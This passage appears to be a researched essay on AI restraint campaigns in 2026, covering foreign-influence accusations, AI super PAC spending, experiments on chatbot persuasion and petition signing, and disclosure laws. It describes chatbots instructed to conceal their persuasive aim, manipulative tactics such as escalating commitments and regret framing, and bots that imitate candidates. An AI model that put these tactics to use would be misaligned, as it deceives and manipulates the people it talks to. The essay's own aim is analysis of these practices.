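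The claim had more success in Washington. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum blamed "foreign-sourced dark money" for some of the opposition. *Republicans probe China’s influence in data center opposition* (Portuondo, 2026) reports that on 4 June, Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee asked the administration to investigate, citing what they called "strong evidence". The trade association TechNet welcomed the request. The next day, Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026) described pro-AI groups' lists of foreign posts. The groups admitted they could not say how many such posts came from China or its proxies. Some of their examples came from South Asia, Africa and Poland, and at least two drew on real news.

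Many of these claims relied on a May report by the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a cryptocurrency advocacy group. The institute says that foreign-tied charities have put more than $2 billion into American advocacy and that much of this money now reaches opponents of data centers. The two donors it names in that passage are Swiss and British. On the day OpenAI published its findings, Senator Tom Cotton (2026) asked the Justice Department to investigate a network "led by the Chinese Communist Party", citing the institute's report rather than OpenAI's.

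OpenAI's report was still useful to people making these accusations. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Adds Fuel to Republican Drive to Label Anti-Data Center Movement* called it a considerable boon to them. The clearest documented use is a 21 July letter to the Justice Department from six House members, published by the Office of Rep. Gooden (2026). In their first footnote, the members cite OpenAI as evidence that foreign-linked entities may be shaping the debate, but they leave out its finding that the operation had gained almost no attention. They then ask the department to investigate advocacy groups and nonprofits, none of which OpenAI had accused of anything.

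The six members also asked whether organizations engaged in public advocacy on "AI infrastructure or export controls" should register as foreign agents. That wording could cover groups that Beijing is unlikely to fund because they want tighter controls on selling chips to China. No super PAC appears to have cited OpenAI's report against a local group or an AI safety organization.

Opponents of data centers mostly answered by pointing to their own members. Elena Schlossberg, an activist in Northern Virginia, told Axios that she knew the opposition was organic because people all over the country had asked her for help. Tim Donaghy of Greenpeace USA said that corporations point to "outside agitators" whenever they want to avoid legitimate criticism. These answers are believable partly because anyone can watch residents fill a council meeting. A group that knows its supporters mainly through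 an email list would find it harder to answer this way.

People who worry about extinction have also come under this suspicion. Cotton complained that Senator Bernie Sanders had held a panel on "the existential threat of AI" with two "Chinese government affiliates" among its four speakers. One was a professor at Tsinghua University and the other a researcher at a Beijing institute for AI safety. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had attacked the same event for inviting foreigners to tell Americans how to regulate AI. Domino Theory's *Report Alleges Chinese Influence Behind the AI Data Center Pushback* adds that Bessent's former chief speechwriter wrote the Bitcoin Policy Institute's report.

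Sanders's panel was public and named its speakers, so it had nothing to do with covert influence. But campaigners for a worldwide treaty need contact with China, because China would have to sign it, so all they can do about this sort of attack is make the contact public and disclose who funds it.

### Whose conduct can discredit a cause

A restraint group has the most control over its own conduct. If it runs persona accounts or invents constituents, it chooses to risk being caught, and it can remove that risk by stopping.

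A group has less control over its allies, and over anyone its critics associate with it, than over its own conduct. PauseAI found this when Acutus condemned it after the attack on Sam Altman's home. A group can choose its coalition partners, write rules for joint campaigns and leave a coalition that breaks them, but it cannot supervise everyone who shares its opinions. It may not learn about an ally's fake accounts until a reporter asks about them.

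Impostors are even harder to control because they don't need the group's cooperation and may not share its goals. The Bandwagon operators presumably cared little about American electricity bills. 404 Media's *AI Grifters Are Making Anti Data Center Slop With AI* found hundreds of Facebook pages posting AI-generated pictures against data centers, such as farmland with a protest message mowed into it, with details changed for each state. One Bangladesh-based page, "Indiana Life", has 44,000 followers, probably a far larger audience than the Chinese comic strips had. A real Indiana group can report such a page and publish a list of its own accounts, but it can't stop a stranger from starting another page.

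No group can prevent a false accusation, because it requires no misconduct, and some people will be ready to believe it. In *Disagree? You Must Be a Bot!*, Wischnewski, Bernemann and colleagues (2021) asked 151 people to judge whether 24 Twitter accounts belonged to humans or bots. Participants who knew Twitter well judged accounts that disagreed with them to be more bot-like than accounts that agreed, whether or not the accounts were bots. The sample was small and the effect did not appear in everyone, but the result suggests that supporters of a data center may sincerely mistake its opponents for bots.

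A group can make the accusation easy to disprove. The Utah nonprofit had tax records that a reporter could check. It could also risk going to court, where the other side can demand internal documents. O'Leary's lawyer has already said that the plaintiffs put their "operations, funding, and coordination" at issue and that he looks forward to examining them. A group with secret persona accounts could not safely bring such a case, even if the charge against it were false, because the documents might reveal the accounts.

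### What happens when people learn that support was fake

Experiments on exposed astroturfing have mostly dealt with companies. *The Influence of Corporate Front-Group Stealth Campaigns* (Pfau, Haigh and colleagues, 2007) tested messages from groups whose names concealed their corporate sponsors. The messages moved participants' attitudes in the sponsor's favor while the sponsor stayed hidden, but participants turned against the company when they learned it was behind the messages.

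*Poisoning the Well* (2023), a survey experiment by the sociologists Edward Walker and Andrew Le, found that people who learned that a company or think tank had covertly sponsored a local advocacy group lost trust in advocacy organizations in general, as well as in the group itself. The wider loss of trust is more worrying for honest campaigners, because a genuine residents' association could lose trust over a front group it had never heard of. The experiment measured what people said after reading a description, and residents may keep more trust in an association that has worked in their town for years. It also did not test sponsorship by foreign governments or the use of AI-generated supporters.

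Warning people about fake comments does not reliably cancel their effect. Zerback, Töpfl and Knöpfle (2021), in *The Disconcerting Potential of Online Disinformation*, showed 2,353 people pro-Russian comments of the kind that paid accounts post. The comments shifted opinions and made people less certain of them, even among participants who had been warned. Only a warning that rebutted the specific arguments helped, and its protection did not last. A covert operator might therefore keep some influence after being exposed, while honest groups on the same side face the distrust. This gives those groups a reason to object to fake support even when it seems to help them.

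### Extreme tactics and the rest of the movement

Research on protest gives more evidence about how one group's methods affect others. In *The Activist's Dilemma*, Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020) ran six experiments in which people read about protests by movements that included animal rights, anti-Trump and anti-abortion campaigners. Some protests were moderate, while others involved extreme acts such as blocking highways or vandalizing property. The extreme tactics reduced support for the movement in all six experiments and for its central cause in five. Participants' earlier views on the issue made little difference. People saw the extreme acts as immoral, felt less connection to the protesters and identified with them less.

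This suggests that a movement's methods can drive away people who agree with its aims. But the protesters in these experiments were open about who they were, so the results apply to astroturfing only by analogy. People who discover a covert campaign may well judge it immoral, even though it doesn't block their way to work, and in the experiments that judgment was the first step in the loss of support.

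Other experiments found that a radical group can help a moderate one. In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), Simpson, Willer and Feinberg told 2,772 participants about factions within the animal rights and climate movements. People supported a moderate faction more when the movement also included a group that used radical tactics, because the moderates looked more reasonable by comparison. Radical demands alone did not have this effect.

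There is also some evidence of this outside the laboratory. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations*, surveyed about 1,400 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil blocked London's orbital motorway. Support for the moderate Friends of the Earth rose from about 50 to 53 percent, and people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil were more likely to have increased their support for Friends of the Earth. The rise was small, and the survey could not rule out every other cause.

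Both findings can be true, since a radical group may lose support for itself and its movement while making a moderate group more attractive. An ally's fake accounts seem unlikely to help moderates in this way, because the public has to be able to tell the groups apart for the comparison to favor the moderates. Just Stop Oil's protesters used their own name, whereas persona accounts pose as the ordinary worried citizens whom a moderate restraint group says it represents, so the public could not easily tell the two apart.

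## The super PACs of 2026 and unequal access to AI persuasion

Operators of persona accounts hide who is speaking, but the two networks that fought over AI policy in the US congressional elections of November 2026 had less need to, because they were registered organizations that could buy attention legally. Their budgets show how unequal the two sides were and make it possible to work out whether cheap AI persuasion would narrow or widen the gap.

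### Who paid

Leading the Future, the super PAC whose contractor apparently used the Acutus site, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that would override state laws. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026), published by the investigative outlet Bellingcat, reported that Leading the Future had received $125 million from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders. Its main opponent, Public First Action, had received $40 million from Anthropic.

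The first figure may be too high. According to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026), Leading the Future had announced more than $125 million by February, when its filings for 2025 showed $50.1 million. By July, the newsletter Citation Needed's tracker counted $75.8 million raised by the network's three committees. Brockman later decided not to complete his promised donation.

The second figure certainly understates the other side's money. Public First Action told Axios in June that it had raised more than $80 million, only $20 million of it from Anthropic. Anthropic gave a second $20 million in July, which brought the total above $100 million. If both sides' announcements are accurate, Leading the Future's advantage was at most 1.25 to 1, not the 3 to 1 that the better-known figures imply.

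Voters can't identify most of the people who gave the rest. Public First Action, a nonprofit that is allowed to keep its donors secret, passes money to three super PACs. Anthropic (2026) says its gifts may pay for public education and policy work but not for influencing elections. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* therefore reasoned that at least $5.5 million of the super PACs' money had come from other, anonymous donors, and found this ironic in a group that demands transparency from AI companies. By early November, according to Koltai's figures, the nonprofit had given the super PACs about $24.3 million, none of which could have been Anthropic's if the restriction held. The restriction also achieves less than it seems to, because $40 million for education frees other donors' money for elections.

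Some donors on this side gave openly. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) lists $1 million from Dario Amodei and a combined total of more than $2 million from employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. These individuals acted on their own opinions, but few other causes have supporters at AI companies who can afford such gifts.

Leading the Future names its donors but has faced an FEC complaint about its payments. Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026) reports an ethics group's allegation that Leading the Future's two affiliates each sent more than 90 percent of their spending to Delaware corporations. The two corporations registered on the same day and gave mail centers as their addresses. A full list of payments would make it easier to find out which contractor used Acutus, and for what.

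### Adverts that left AI out

Koltai examined more than 300 online video campaigns and found that each network told different voters opposite things. An advert for Ben McAdams, a Democratic candidate in Utah, praised him for having "fought back against MAGA", President Trump's movement. Another promoted Chris Gober, a Republican in Texas, as a "MAGA warrior". Leading the Future's money paid for both. Public First Action's super PACs did much the same in Texas, supporting a Republican and a Democrat with adverts that took opposite attitudes to Trump. None of these adverts mentioned AI.

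Each network has one arm for Democrats ("Think Big" and "Jobs and Democracy") and one for Republicans ("American Mission" and "Defending Our Values"). None of these names mentions AI, so someone who read the sponsor's name at the end of an advert would have to look up the sponsor's funding to learn that AI policy was the reason for the advert.

Political consultants could fairly answer that donors may support a candidate for any reason, and that adverts always discuss what voters already care about. The McAdams advert may be entirely accurate. But if he wins, his victory will not be evidence of what Utah voters think about AI regulation. This matters more to restraint groups than to the industry, because a law restraining AI has to survive later elections. A Republican who wins as an ally of Trump, with help from supporters of AI safety, has promised his voters nothing about AI, so he can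 later drop the issue without disappointing anyone but a donor.

People can easily write two contradictory adverts without AI. With AI, a campaign could give every voter a different argument, and the contradictions might go unnoticed. Koltai could compare the adverts because Google keeps a public archive of political advertising. A chatbot conversation leaves no public copy, so a campaign could describe a candidate as Trump's friend to one voter and his enemy to the next. A restraint group that uses a chatbot could publish the chatbot's instructions, so that journalists can at least check that it makes the same case to everyone.

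Paid influencers present a related problem. Build American AI, the nonprofit arm of Leading the Future, offered creators sample lines that WIRED obtained. One began "I just learned" and said that China was trying hard to beat the United States in AI and might obtain personal data about the speaker's children. Even if a label named Build American AI as the client, viewers would not learn from it that the group had also supplied the influencer's claim to have just learned this.

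Restraint advocates such as the Future of Life Institute also pay creators. They can pay for an audience's attention by funding a series about AI safety and leaving the opinions to the creator. But if they supply a script about what the creator "just learned", they are paying for false testimony, much like the letter produced by the tool that invented a period of unemployment for Rachel Antell. In either case, the video itself has to name the funder, because a newspaper report about the funding does little for someone who sees only the video.

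### What the spending achieved

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). The largest fight was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th District. Leading the Future, which is allied with the AI industry, spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

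The networks also opposed each other in Florida's 25th District. Public First's Republican arm spent $857,426 on the challenger, Scott Singer, and Leading the Future's Democratic arm spent $259,574 on the incumbent, Jared Moskowitz, who won. The side that wanted stronger safeguards outspent its opponent in both races and lost both. These two results don't show that money is useless, because a network may spend most where its candidate is already in trouble.

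Win rates are even less informative, because an organization can improve its record by giving small sums to candidates who are going to win anyway. Leading the Future copied its strategy from Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that Fairshake had won all 74 races in which its candidate was already the favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future also spent most of its general election money on safe seats.

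That caution may have been a response to public hostility. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) calculated in late October that the AI networks had put $50.7 million into the primaries but only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general election races. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, which monitors campaign finance, told Sledge that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". Sam Altman said the same month that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

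The most expensive effort in a competitive general election race also failed. Two pro-industry super PACs spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, turned the industry's support into a nickname, "Data Center Darline," and won by about four points. This looks like backlash, but nobody measured how many votes it moved, and Democrats did well across the country that night. Most Republicans whom either AI network supported in the closest races lost, including some funded by AI safety advocates, so the party label may explain these losses better than the donors do.

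Political spending can also influence legislators without changing how people vote in elections. White attributes much of the crypto industry's power to legislators' fear of its spending. A state legislator who watched $8.1 million go into adverts against Bores might quietly drop an AI bill, and this would not show up in any election result. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) argues that spending of this kind drowns out ordinary voters and gives corporations the policies they paid for. The elections give little support to the claim that corporations get those policies, but the claim about drowning out voters does not depend on who won. The center includes Anthropic among the donors it criticizes and counts its money in a total of more than $180 million. Restraint advocates who accept the center's argument have to apply it to the millions spent by their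 own side too.

### How well AI persuades people to act

Both networks relied mostly on ordinary advertising, so their results don't show what AI persuasion can do. The best evidence of its effects comes from experiments, and until recently most of these measured only opinions.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., *Science*, 2025) tested 19 AI models on 76,977 people and 707 political issues. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51 percent more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27 percent. Personalization and larger models mattered less than filling the conversation with information. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, so a restraint group that asked for the most convincing chatbot possible could expect more errors like the survey figure Samin's chatbot invented.

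*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) then tested whether chatbots could get people to act. The researchers recruited 14,779 adults in Britain and assigned each one a real petition, on a subject such as nuclear war, child poverty or pig farming. Most participants had a text conversation with a leading model that tried to persuade them to sign, while a control group discussed a neutral topic such as recycling. After about seven minutes of conversation, participants could sign the petition with their own name and email address. The researchers counted a signature only if the participant completed every step.

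Persuasion raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first study, from September 2025, and by 19.7 points in the second, from March 2026. The second study used some newer models, but it also changed the instructions and some of the petitions, so better models may not explain the larger effect. Participants also became more willing to give money to the organizations behind the petitions. The effects on signing were as large as those in many earlier experiments with face-to-face canvassers, and often larger, though those experiments differed too much for a close comparison.

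The second study compared eight strategies. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst way to get signatures, which rose by 16.2 points. A combined strategy, which let the model choose among all the techniques, did best at 23.7 points. A democratic campaign should hesitate to use some of those techniques, such as leading people through a series of growing commitments or making them imagine how much they would regret doing nothing. But helping people plan when and how to act raised signatures by 21.2 points, only slightly less than the combination. A restraint group could use that method, limit its chatbot to a few facts that staff have checked, and apparently lose few signatures.

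The models in the experiment were instructed not to reveal that they were trying to persuade. Participants had consented to take part in a study and learned the truth afterwards, but a campaign that copied the method would be deceiving the public. A chatbot that announces its purpose, as Samin's does, might get fewer signatures because people would be on their guard, though the study cannot show how many fewer.

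Its other main weakness is that the researchers paid participants for their attention. Outside a survey, most people close an advert or ignore a chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that getting people into a conversation may be harder than choosing what to say to them. Signing a petition also takes a minute and costs nothing, whereas a restraint campaign eventually needs people to vote, attend meetings and call their representatives.

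None of the petitions concerned the danger of advanced AI. The closest was a petition against facial recognition by the civil liberties group Liberty. The effects were fairly consistent across the petitions, which suggests that AI can win signatures for limits on an AI product. This is weaker evidence that it can win them for limits on superintelligence, because most people have seen a camera and can imagine it misidentifying them, but to worry about extinction by AI they have to accept a long argument about systems nobody has built.

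### Cheaper persuasion and smaller groups

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies* (Chen et al., 2025) reports two survey experiments with 10,417 people, in which chatbots were about as persuasive as real campaign adverts once people were exposed to either. After adding the cost of reaching people, the researchers estimated that chatbots would cost $48 to $74 per voter persuaded, compared with $100 for traditional methods. But they also estimated that campaigns could expand the traditional methods much more easily.

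Optimists can see this as good news for small groups, because a volunteer organization that could never afford a consultant or canvassers can afford a chatbot that answers thousands of people at any hour. Pessimists reply that the companies can buy the same chatbot and show it to far more people. In a simple model, either side can be right, depending on which cost falls.

Let *B* be a group's budget, *F* the fixed cost of starting a campaign (strategy, data, the first advert), and *c* the cost of each additional person persuaded. The number of people it persuades is

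*N* = (*B* − *F*)/*c*.

If we ignore fixed costs and assume it costs $100 to persuade one person, the richer side's $125 million in Koltai's report persuades 1.25 million people and the poorer side's $40 million persuades 0.40 million, a gap of 0.85 million. If AI cuts the cost to $55, they persuade about 2.27 million and 0.73 million. The ratio is still about 3 to 1, but the gap grows to 1.55 million. The gap matters more than the ratio in an election, because people persuaded in opposite directions cancel out.

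Now suppose that AI cuts the fixed cost from $2 million to $50,000 and leaves the cost per person at $100. The gap between the two large networks stays at 850,000 people, since each saves the same amount. But a group with $500,000, which previously couldn't run a campaign, can now persuade 4,500 people. A hundred such groups could persuade 450,000, more than the $40 million network. Whether AI helps the weaker side therefore depends partly on how many small groups each side has. Restraint advocates probably have more people willing to start such groups, though residents who want jobs from a data center could use the same tools.

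The example exaggerates the advantage of money. The real budgets were $125 million and $100 million, much closer than 3 to 1. With those budgets, a fall in the cost of persuading one person from $100 to $55 widens the gap only from 0.25 million people to about 0.45 million. The example also treats the last dollar as persuading as many people as the first, whereas a campaign usually reaches the easiest people early and then pays to show the same advert to the same voters again. Even the example's gap of 1.55 million people is only about 0.6 percent of American adults, far fewer than the number who turned against local data centers between spring and August.

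Groups that want a pause or a ban, however, have much less money than Public First Action. The Future of Life Institute's advertising campaign of up to $8 million would persuade 80,000 people at the old price and about 145,000 at the new one. The comparison would be even worse for PauseAI's volunteers.

It is also doubtful that fixed costs keep small groups out. *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (Ridout and Franz, 2026) gives totals that work out at about $470,000 per advert. Generating a video costs a tiny fraction of that, so most of the money presumably went on showing the adverts to people. AI doesn't lower the price of television time or a place in someone's feed. If every campaign can produce endless good material, competition for attention may even push those prices up.

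Researchers in the petition experiment paid participants £12 an hour, so seven minutes of a participant's time cost about £1.40. If a conversation raises the chance of signing by 19.7 percentage points, each extra signature costs about £7, excluding the rest of the survey and the model's fees. A group with £70,000 could in theory buy 10,000 extra signatures. But an official who learned that the group had paid people to listen would have good reason to discount the petition, and a richer opponent could use the same method on a larger scale.

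Small groups can reach people through their members' personal relationships, which money can't easily buy. A nurse who sends her colleagues a link to an honest chatbot gets their attention because they know her. A restraint group with limited money may do better by helping members explain the issue to people they know than by trying to match the industry's advertising. AI could help with the explanations, but the members have to be real people who are willing to take part.

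### Developers as suppliers and opponents

When a campaign for AI restraint uses a leading model, it buys access from a company it wants to restrain. Older movements have seldom depended so directly on their opponents for the tools to make their case. Tobacco companies, for example, do not own the printing presses that health campaigners use.

The most obvious risk is that the developer cuts the group off. OpenAI decides when to enforce its ban on political campaigning, so it could apply the ban strictly to a critic and overlook violations by a friend. There is no evidence that it has done so.

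A developer may also learn what the group is planning, just as OpenAI's investigators read the prompts of the China-linked operators. Few people would object to that investigation, but a restraint group that uses a commercial chatbot to compare legislators' weak points is storing its strategy with a company that has its own lobbyists. Even if the company promises not to read the group's prompts, the group has to trust that promise.

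Subtle bias would be harder to discover than a ban. No individual user would notice if a developer changed its model so that conversations in favor of AI regulation raised petition signing by 16 percentage points instead of 19.7. A group might need a trial with nearly 3,000 people on each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The change could also be unintentional, since training a model to sound balanced about its own industry might weaken its arguments for regulation.

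Developers can also keep their best systems for themselves, so a company may have a stronger model than any campaigner can buy. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected cybersecurity defenders because it could find serious software flaws. In persuasion, a stronger model may be only a small advantage. The results of the petition experiment were broadly similar across models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and in the *Science* study training and instructions mattered more than model size.

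Given those findings, restraint groups can reduce their dependence by running an open model on their own computers for anything confidential and keeping their instructions in a form that works with several companies' products. This takes some technical skill, which is another reason cheap AI may favor groups with engineers among their members.

Choosing a supplier that is friendlier to AI restraint solves less. A group might prefer Claude to ChatGPT because Anthropic's proposals would let governments slow or block the release of dangerous models. But relying on Anthropic's tools could raise the same doubts about the group's independence as taking the company's money.

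### Persuading people or getting them to care

Campaigns for AI restraint may already have majority support on regulation, although much of the argument about AI persuasion assumes they have to change people's minds. When Anthropic (2026) announced its first gift to Public First Action, it cited a poll in which 69 percent of Americans thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI. Campaign Legal Center cites a Gallup poll in which 70 percent opposed building AI data centers in their area. In November, according to Stan, voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures. These votes are stronger evidence than a poll because they had consequences.

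A majority can support a policy too weakly to influence a legislator. Imagine a district with 100,000 voters, of whom 69,000 want stricter rules but only 2,000 would change their vote over it. If a campaign persuades 1,000 opponents to agree, the majority grows to 70,000, but the legislator has little reason to notice. Getting 1,000 existing supporters to treat AI as a deciding issue would instead raise the number of votes at risk from 2,000 to 3,000. Anthropic describes its gifts as an attempt to "raise the salience" of AI policy, which means making the issue matter more to people when they decide how to vote or what to demand.

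The petition experiment suggests that AI suits this task. The chatbots changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the cause, but they increased signing mainly among people who already had. A restraint group could therefore focus on its sympathizers, tell them openly that it wants their help, and use AI to explain a bill or find the date of a hearing. This is easier to defend than covertly trying to persuade opponents, because it helps people act on views they already hold.

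A signature obtained this way is still weak evidence of commitment. A plan to attend a hearing is a better goal, because the supporter has to carry it out after the conversation ends.

Adverts that never mention AI don't make the issue more salient to voters. This may help Leading the Future, whose positions are unpopular. Public First's super PACs had less reason to avoid the subject, and if the polls are right, they were leaving out their more popular argument. An advert that praises a candidate's attitude to Trump might help to elect an ally, but it doesn't make voters more likely to ask about AI at the next town meeting.

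The polls are less encouraging for groups that want more than regulation. People who oppose a local data center may have no opinion about superintelligence, and people who want the government to do more may want labels on fake videos but oppose a treaty that halted research. ControlAI and PauseAI still have to persuade many of these people that the danger is real and that a ban would reduce it. Even Public First Action, which makes milder demands, thought some persuasion was necessary. In July it set out to win more Republicans over to AI safeguards, according to *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

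No chatbot could have drawn as much attention to the issue as Jacob Coxon's resignation did. But many people who read Coxon's posts must have wondered what they could do, and an honest chatbot could have told each of them which bill was before Congress and how to reach their representative.

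## Disclosure laws and experiments on AI labels

A restraint group that uses a chatbot to tell people which AI bill is before Congress is fully honest only if they know that they are talking to software and who runs it. Whether the group must legally tell them depends on the country and, in the United States, also on the state and on whether the message concerns an election or a bill.

| Rules | Who must disclose | What they must disclose | Is advocacy about legislation covered? |
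|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Providers of chatbots, and organizations that publish deepfakes or some AI-written text | That AI is involved | Yes |
| EU political advertising regulation | Sponsors and publishers of adverts | That the advert is political, who paid, and how they targeted it | Yes |
| California's bot law | Anyone who uses a bot to sway an election | That it is a bot | No |
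| State deepfake laws | Usually anyone who distributes the content | That the content is manipulated | Rarely, since most concern candidates |
| US federal election law | Buyers of election adverts | Who paid | No |

### European rules

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the AI Act, deferred the rules for high-risk systems but left most of Article 50 on schedule. DLA Piper's *Deployer obligations under the AI Act* describes the one exception, a now-expired extension that gave developers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated output.

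The EU AI Act requires chatbot providers to tell users that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious from context, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains. A restraint group that launches a chatbot under its own name would probably count as the provider. Organizations must also label deepfakes and AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest. The duty is lighter for satire and art, and text that an editor has signed off is exempt, according to the trade site Net Influencer. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

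The Act's labeling rules aren't limited to elections, so they apply equally to an AI-written article calling for a treaty on superintelligence and one about a candidate. But a group doesn't have to label articles that its staff check and approve. This exemption is reasonable if the staff really edit the articles, but a largely automated site like Acutus could try to claim it in Europe. An AI-written letter to a member of parliament apparently needs no label either, because it isn't published.

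Under the EU's separate regulation on political advertising, adverts must name their sponsors, and people targeted using their personal data must be told how the targeting worked. Its definition of political advertising includes messages designed to influence a legislative or regulatory process, so it covers a restraint group's paid advert for a bill. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) points out that the regulation does not govern AI chatbots. A group could therefore have to name itself in an advert, while the chatbot that the advert links to would only have to disclose that it is AI.

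Britain, where ControlAI does much of its lobbying, has no rule that requires organizations to label AI-generated images, according to Charity Digital.

### American rules and the free speech objections

Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) called US federal legislation on political AI "essentially nonexistent". In 2024 the Federal Election Commission declined to write a new rule and said that its existing ban on fraudulently impersonating candidates also applies to AI. In October 2026, Representative Shontel Brown proposed a bill requiring a disclaimer or an "AI" symbol on simulated video or audio of candidates. The bill would not cover an advert in which a synthetic scientist urges Congress to ban superintelligence, because the scientist isn't a candidate.

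Issue groups face a firmer federal limit on phone calls. The Federal Communications Commission ruled in February 2024 that AI-generated voices count as artificial voices under the robocall law. A group campaigning for AI restraint therefore generally needs a person's consent before calling their mobile phone with an AI voice, whatever the call is about.

FiftyPlusOne reports that at least 29 states have laws on AI in campaign adverts. Most require a label only on adverts that show candidates doing or saying something they didn't. Many apply only in the last 60 or 90 days before an election, and many only if someone meant to harm a candidate. In most of these states, a restraint group could run an unlabelled advert in which an invented, AI-generated mother describes what a chatbot did to her son, because she isn't a candidate.

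Even for candidates, it is unclear what disclosure laws cover. Oregon's law applies to depictions that a reasonable person would take for real. OPB (2026) asked whether that includes a campaign video by Jonathan Lockwood that gave the governor glowing red eyes and another politician claws. In Michigan, a supporter of the congressional candidate Bridget Brink filed a complaint accusing a super PAC of altering a video so that Donald Trump seemed to hold a folder with Brink's picture on it (News From The States, 2026). This subtler kind of fake is more likely to need a label, but the requirement can be enforced only if someone notices the alteration.

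California's 2018 bot law forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to influence a vote in an election. A vote in the legislature is not an election, so the law apparently doesn't cover a bot that recruits supporters for an AI bill. SB 1159, the state's new law on AI-assisted public comments, covers messages to government agencies but not messages to other citizens.

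California has had less success in regulating synthetic content about candidates. A 2024 law, AB 2839, banned materially deceptive content around elections and required labels on parodies. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody advert with a synthetic Kamala Harris voice, sued. A federal judge blocked most of the law within weeks and ruled in August 2025 that it violated the First Amendment. The Mercury News' *AI-generated content is flooding political campaigns* (2026) reported that legislators were trying again to regulate such content.

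Opponents of these laws argue that a compulsory label can ruin a joke, that it forces people to speak against their will, and that officials could use a vague word like "deceptive" against their critics. US courts have been more willing to accept rules that require disclosing who paid for an advert. The Supreme Court upheld sponsor disclosure for election adverts in *Citizens United* (2010), but in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995) it protected a woman who had handed out anonymous leaflets against a school tax. A volunteer with an AI-drafted leaflet about a data center is closer to her position than to a super PAC's, so a law requiring the volunteer to label the leaflet would be harder to defend than one requiring a large advertiser to name its donors.

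The state laws have not made disclosure routine. In *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026) ran detection software on the websites, emails and X posts of 12,977 candidates from 2023 to 2025. AI content rose significantly, and campaigns that used it often didn't disclose it. Candidates in states with AI laws used modestly less of it in federal races but no less in state and local ones. These results are only weak evidence that the laws failed, because most of the laws allow ordinary AI text and pictures without a label.

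### A texting bot and a labeled falsehood

Companies now sell campaigns text conversations in which a bot imitates the candidate. Javaid (2026) reported for NPR in *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* that a person usually writes the first message and the software takes over when the voter replies. The software can answer within 30 seconds in any language, and it records what each voter wants for use in later messages. One firm, Vector Political, had sent 2.5 million texts by July and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every hundred texts. The firm says some people talk to its bots for hours.

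In California and North Dakota, campaigns that use AI bots to text voters must disclose the bot in the first message. Voters elsewhere may never learn that they were texting with a bot instead of the candidate. Josh Justice, who runs a texting platform built for human volunteers, thinks campaigns should always tell people immediately, but says a disclaimer "defeats the purpose" of texting voters. He has a commercial reason to dislike the companies selling these bots, which are new competitors to his own. Their clients also seem uneasy, since the companies told NPR that few want to go public.

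A restraint group could use the same product to text people in the voice of a famous scientist who had agreed to it. If the texts asked for support for a bill, California's bot law, as worded, would not cover them. Recipients would believe that a busy expert had spent half an hour on their questions, and the scientist would have to answer for everything the bot said. Nathan Rifkin, whose company works for progressive campaigns, warned that people can lead chatbots to say "some pretty horrific things".

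Dale Leal (2026), in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*, put the number of known AI-made adverts at more than 200 by late October. Ecarma (2026), in *Disinformation, browbeating, and slop*, described one of the fakes from Elon Musk's America PAC, in which Manny Rutinel, a Democratic candidate for the House in Colorado, holds a sign calling himself a "Radical" next to a hammer and sickle. America PAC labelled the image in small print as one that "depicts speech or conduct that falsely appears to be authentic or truthful".

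The PAC probably used this wording to follow the law, since Colorado's 2024 statute on synthetic depictions of candidates prescribes nearly the same words. Ecarma instead read it as an acknowledgment that the PAC meant to deceive voters. Following the law would reflect badly on the rule, because a campaign can comply by publishing a falsehood and admitting in tiny letters that it is false. Many people scrolling past will see only the sign. Even those who read the small print may be affected. The philosopher Cailin O'Connor told Axios that a fake can leave people with bad feelings about someone even when they know it is fake. Adding such a line would not make it fair for a restraint group to invent a video of an AI executive laughing about extinction.

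### Whether a label weakens the argument

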